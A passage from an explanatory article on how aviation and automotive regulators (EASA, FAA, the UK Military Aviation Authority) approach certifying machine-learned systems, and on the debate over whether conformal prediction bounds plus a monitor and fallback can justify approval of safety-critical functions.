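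EASA has since reported on a two-year research project that looked for practical ways to meet the learning objectives, including guarantees of generalisation. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September, the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next guidance (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" that may operate without a person present. The consultation on that draft ended on 12 August.

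EASA (2026) has also suggested questions for other countries' authorities to ask, and a single coverage figure is not enough to answer any of them. The questions include whether validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how the evidence connects to the safety assessment, and how the operator will detect data drift after deployment.

Industry is writing a standard of its own, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page for the European working group still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. According to the glossary of The Air Current, an aviation news service, the first version will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning. A clearance predictor trained on recorded drives would fit, but a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning would not. By 30 June 2027, the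 group plans to publish an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US Federal Aviation Administration report from June 2026, assesses ways to verify learned systems, including run-time monitoring and plans for handling failures. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Its abstract calls for better ways to manage model uncertainty but does not mention conformal prediction. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so the report probably misses much of the recent work on conformal methods in control.

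Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) is more cautious about quantifying risk. It warns that AI differs from conventional software, especially in its low-level requirements and their verification, and that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify in a safety case. It sees no general solution without "architectural mitigation", which could include a monitor and fallback. If developers do quantify the risks, it wants the safety case to include the uncertainty in their estimates.

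Different documents are relevant to the car in the example, including UL 4600 (a standard for autonomous products built around a safety case), ISO/PAS 8800 (on AI in road vehicles), UN vehicle regulations and China's GB 44721-2026. Meeting an EASA objective gives a carmaker no credit under any of them. The team and the authority should agree early which requirement the conformal bound is meant to satisfy.

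### The dispute over critical functions

Supporters of conformal prediction regard it as a natural basis for approving learned systems. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, argue that its guaranteed confidence levels make it extremely useful for building trustworthy AI. It is also easy to audit, because an assessor given the 999 scores from the sample argument can sort them and confirm the margin in minutes without inspecting the network. The assumptions are explicit, so engineers can look for evidence against each one. The alternative is often the network's own confidence score, which Zouzou and colleagues describe as unreliable and without any statistical guarantee.

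Critics object that the guarantee is an average and holds only while conditions stay the same. The most critical functions must work in rare and changing conditions, which contribute least to an average and are the hardest to calibrate for. For example, coverage can average 99.9% over a year of mostly dry roads and still be too low to protect a passenger on an icy bridge.

The 3/n limit applies to every method that relies on testing, so it is no reason to reject conformal prediction in particular. But conventional aircraft software does not rely on such tests alone. Its developers also trace each piece of code to a requirement and check it, with more rigour where a failure could have worse effects. EASA notes that a learned model's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully in this way. The certification case for a neural network would therefore have to rely on statistical evidence more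 heavily than the case for ordinary software ever has.

The critics are therefore right about functions where a single error is catastrophic and nothing else can prevent the accident. For these functions, no realistic number of drives would support the claim, even with a conformal bound.

The objection is weaker when a separately verified fallback backs up the learned controller. If conditions change so that 5% of drives contain a miss instead of 1%, the sample claim weakens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, provided the change has not also impaired the radar or the brakes. The team would also have a good chance of noticing the change, because if every miss trips the monitor, 1,000 drives would produce about 50 interventions instead of 10, most of them without an accident.
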